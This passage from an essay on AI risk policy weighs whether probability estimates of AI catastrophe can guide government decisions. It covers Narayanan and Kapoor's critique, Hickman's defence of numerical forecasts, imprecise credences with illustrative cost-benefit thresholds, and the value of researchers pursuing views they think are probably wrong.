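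For AI, a weight close to zero on gloomy models is hard to defend. About half of the researchers in Grace's latest survey put the risk at 10% or more, and a person who gives gloomy models less than 0.5% credence must be almost certain that all of them are badly wrong. But a weight of 10% is no easier to defend than 3% or 30%, which would put the floor at 0.6% or 6%. Any of these weights would justify the $10 billion programme but not the $10 trillion ban.

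An agnostic should also assign probabilities to the different effects a precaution could have. Suppose a restriction has a 90% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point and a 10% chance of raising it by ten. On average, it raises the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The reader with the low prior also thought that most safety research has no measurable effect, because the dangerous systems don't exist yet. If so, f is close to zero, and even a high risk wouldn't make the research worth funding.

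### The case against using these probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore such estimates, though they don't object to forecasts in academic work or private decisions. They think a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that doesn't rest on controversial beliefs reasonable people reject. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider three kinds of evidence that could support a probability, and find none of them for AI risk.

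Past frequencies work well for coin tosses and fairly well for car accidents, where the choice of data might change an insurer's estimate by 20%. They work less well for political events. Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no exact precedent, belonged to wider classes such as failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor think the reference class problem is far worse for AI catastrophe, because no one can infer from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine.

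A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is an attempt to predict how much computing power a human-level system would need, based on guesses about the brain. Even if those guesses are right, they don't show whether people could control the system.

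That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. Participants' written reasons were mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

Track records don't help either, in their view, because overestimating very small risks hardly worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster does worse on one standard score, and around a trillion on another.

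These numbers are so large because only one event in a hundred in their example has a probability below 1%. A test using only very unlikely events would be much quicker. If someone gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happened, that would suggest the figure was too high, since it would happen only about 5% of the time if 1% were correct. For AI, it is difficult to find 300 events that resemble a catastrophe closely enough to be informative.

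Narayanan and Kapoor also list reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk. They accept that there are reasons forecasters might underestimate it too, but leave them aside because people use high estimates to justify restrictions.

*AI as Normal Technology* compares the risk of misaligned AI to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then ruled out an impact. The true risk from misalignment may likewise be zero, and research might show this. But until those measurements came in, 2% was the right figure for anyone who had to decide how seriously to take YR4.

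### What governments would do instead

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They suggest many policies that would be useful whatever AI turns out to be like, such as early warning systems, compulsory reporting of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licences for developers or bans on publishing a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it). They think such policies are hard to enforce, concentrate power and leave society exposed if the one barrier fails.

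*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, accepts some precautions but sets a higher standard for measures that act on anticipated harm, burden people who aren't directly responsible for it, or bypass the normal democratic process. Voluntary testing before a model's release does little of this, so it faces a lower standard. The essay argues that restrictions could delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months, and that governments should use that time to help hospitals, schools and power grids defend themselves. It admits that the US government has done little of this defensive work so far, because it requires many agencies to cooperate.

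One group of the policies Narayanan and Kapoor propose isn't safe on every view of AI. Encouraging companies to publish powerful models would make the means of defence more widely available if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. Whether that is wise depends on the probability of a dangerous superintelligence, which they don't want governments to use.

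### Deciding without a number

A government that declines to state a probability still has to decide. If it accepts the invented costs and benefits above and rejects the $10 trillion ban, it acts as if the risk were below 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government may refuse the ban for a different reason, because it can't justify the burden to the people who would bear it, just as a jury can acquit someone for lack of proof without concluding that the person is probably innocent. This is a fair defence of a high standard of evidence, but they also predict that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. That prediction has no better reference class, theory or track record behind it than the ones they reject. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for Metaculus, responds to this claim by asking "by how much?" She argues that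 anyone who calls a risk "negligible" has already made a vague forecast.

Her best argument for numbers is that they make beliefs easier to check. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it did. Her figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000. The mistake helps to make her point, since nobody would notice it if the person had only said "negligible" and "more worried".

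She also points to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put its probability at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, while news articles contradicted one another. The invasion came 13 days later. This example shows that numerical forecasts can be useful for an event without a clear reference class. It is weaker support for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because the Ukraine forecasters could watch troops gather and learned the outcome within weeks.

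A reader of the 2024 essay also pointed out that a risk estimate can be low because people are expected to prevent the disaster. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course for the Earth, people would probably try to deflect it, so the chance of an impact might be low, but someone would still need to deflect it. Someone may put AI risk at 2% because they expect governments to impose strict controls, and a government that cites the 2% as a reason not to impose them has misread it. For a policy decision, forecasters should estimate the risk with the policy and without it. Surveys that collect only a single probability don't provide both estimates.

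### Ranges instead of single numbers

Some philosophers think a credence can be a range, called an imprecise credence. If you know that a coin is fair, your credence in heads is exactly 50%. If someone may have bent it in either direction, you might say "30% to 70%", because nothing you know favours one figure in that range over another. An imprecise credence is a middle position between giving one figure and giving none, since it reflects poor evidence but can still exclude some answers.

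*Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, by a doctoral researcher who studies how to quantify the risk, gives an extreme example. The researcher puts the chance of human-level AI within 10 to 40 years at between 5% and 95%, and the chance that it would then lead to catastrophe at between 0.1% and 95%. These ranges may reflect an unstable opinion more than an imprecise credence in the philosophers' sense, but they make decisions difficult in the same way.

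Suppose that human-level AI is definitely coming, so that only the range from 0.1% to 95% matters. Every figure in it is high enough to justify the $10 billion programme. The threshold for the $10 trillion ban is 10%, which lies inside the range, so some figures support the ban and others don't. There are several ways to choose, none of them satisfactory:

- **Allow any option that is best on some figure in the range.** This permits both imposing the ban and rejecting it, so it gives no guidance.
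- **Choose the option with the least bad worst case.** This favours the ban, unless the ban could itself cause a catastrophe. If it could, both options have terrible worst cases.
- **Pick one figure from the range.** The midpoint is about 48%, and the geometric mean of the odds at the two ends is 12%. If the lower end were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the midpoint would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to 4% and no longer support the ban. Few people could say which lower end was correct.

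Evidence doesn't narrow such a range quickly either. An event four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't would move the ends from 0.1% and 95% to 0.4% and 98.7%, and the decision about the ban would still be unsettled.

People whose risk estimates span a wide range can look for actions that do well across the whole range. *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments prepare for many scenarios by building the capacity to govern advanced AI before they know what it will be like. The research organisation RAND describes resilience as a hedge, because a country that manages AI risks well may eventually do better than one that developed the technology first. This advice is sensible while the options stay open, but a government that waits for better evidence accepts the risk in the meantime. If the high estimates are right, it may find out too late to respond.

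### Working on a view you think is probably wrong

If everyone only copied the experts, no one would contribute new evidence, just as a crowd guessing a cow's weight would add no information if its members only copied other people's guesses. Lewis accepts that modesty can be "parasitic" in this way.

Lewis proposes separating what people believe from what they work on. A researcher can build a model that contradicts the experts and argue for it as well as possible, while accepting that it is probably mistaken. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who compares himself to a "worker ant" that nudges his profession towards the truth. Sumner develops his views independently of the consensus, but says that a dictator who shared his views should carry out the consensus policy.

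A group can gain when some of its members use a method that is probably wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 researchers want to solve a problem and have two methods, one with an 80% chance of being the right one and the other with a 20% chance. If the first method is right, 100 people using it will succeed 90% of the time, and 90 people will succeed 89% of the time. If the second is right, ten people using it will succeed 40% of the time. When everyone uses the first method, the chance of a solution is 0.8 × 90% = 72%. If ten people switch to the second, it rises to 0.8 × 89% + 0.2 × 40% = 79%. Those ten should still think it 80% likely that they are using the wrong method.

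A researcher who defers to a low estimate of AI risk can still spend years studying how a catastrophe might happen. Someone who defers to a high estimate can still look for the best arguments that AI will be safe, which would help correct the imbalance that worries Sempere. Not everybody has to do such work. Chappell mostly defers to people he trusts on which specific problems deserve attention, but he thinks communities benefit from members who investigate something new.

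Modesty may weaken motivation, since it may be hard to devote a career to an idea while believing that it is probably a dead end. Lewis suspects that people who make great discoveries often have to be overconfident. If so, he would treat their overconfidence as a drawback for the community to limit. The community could divide the labour, with bold researchers looking for new ideas and more cautious people judging how likely those ideas are to be right. This works only if the cautious people don't mistake the bold researchers' confidence for evidence.

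In 2017, Lewis thought that members of the effective altruism and rationalist communities dismissed outside experts too easily but deferred heavily to a few of their own leaders. As a result, he thought, they had neither the accuracy that comes from modesty nor the variety of ideas that might come from doing without it.

The separation is also easier to defend for research than for decisions that affect other people. A researcher who pursues an unlikely theory mostly risks their own time. A laboratory director puts everyone else at risk by releasing a powerful system because they privately consider the danger negligible, when equally informed people disagree.
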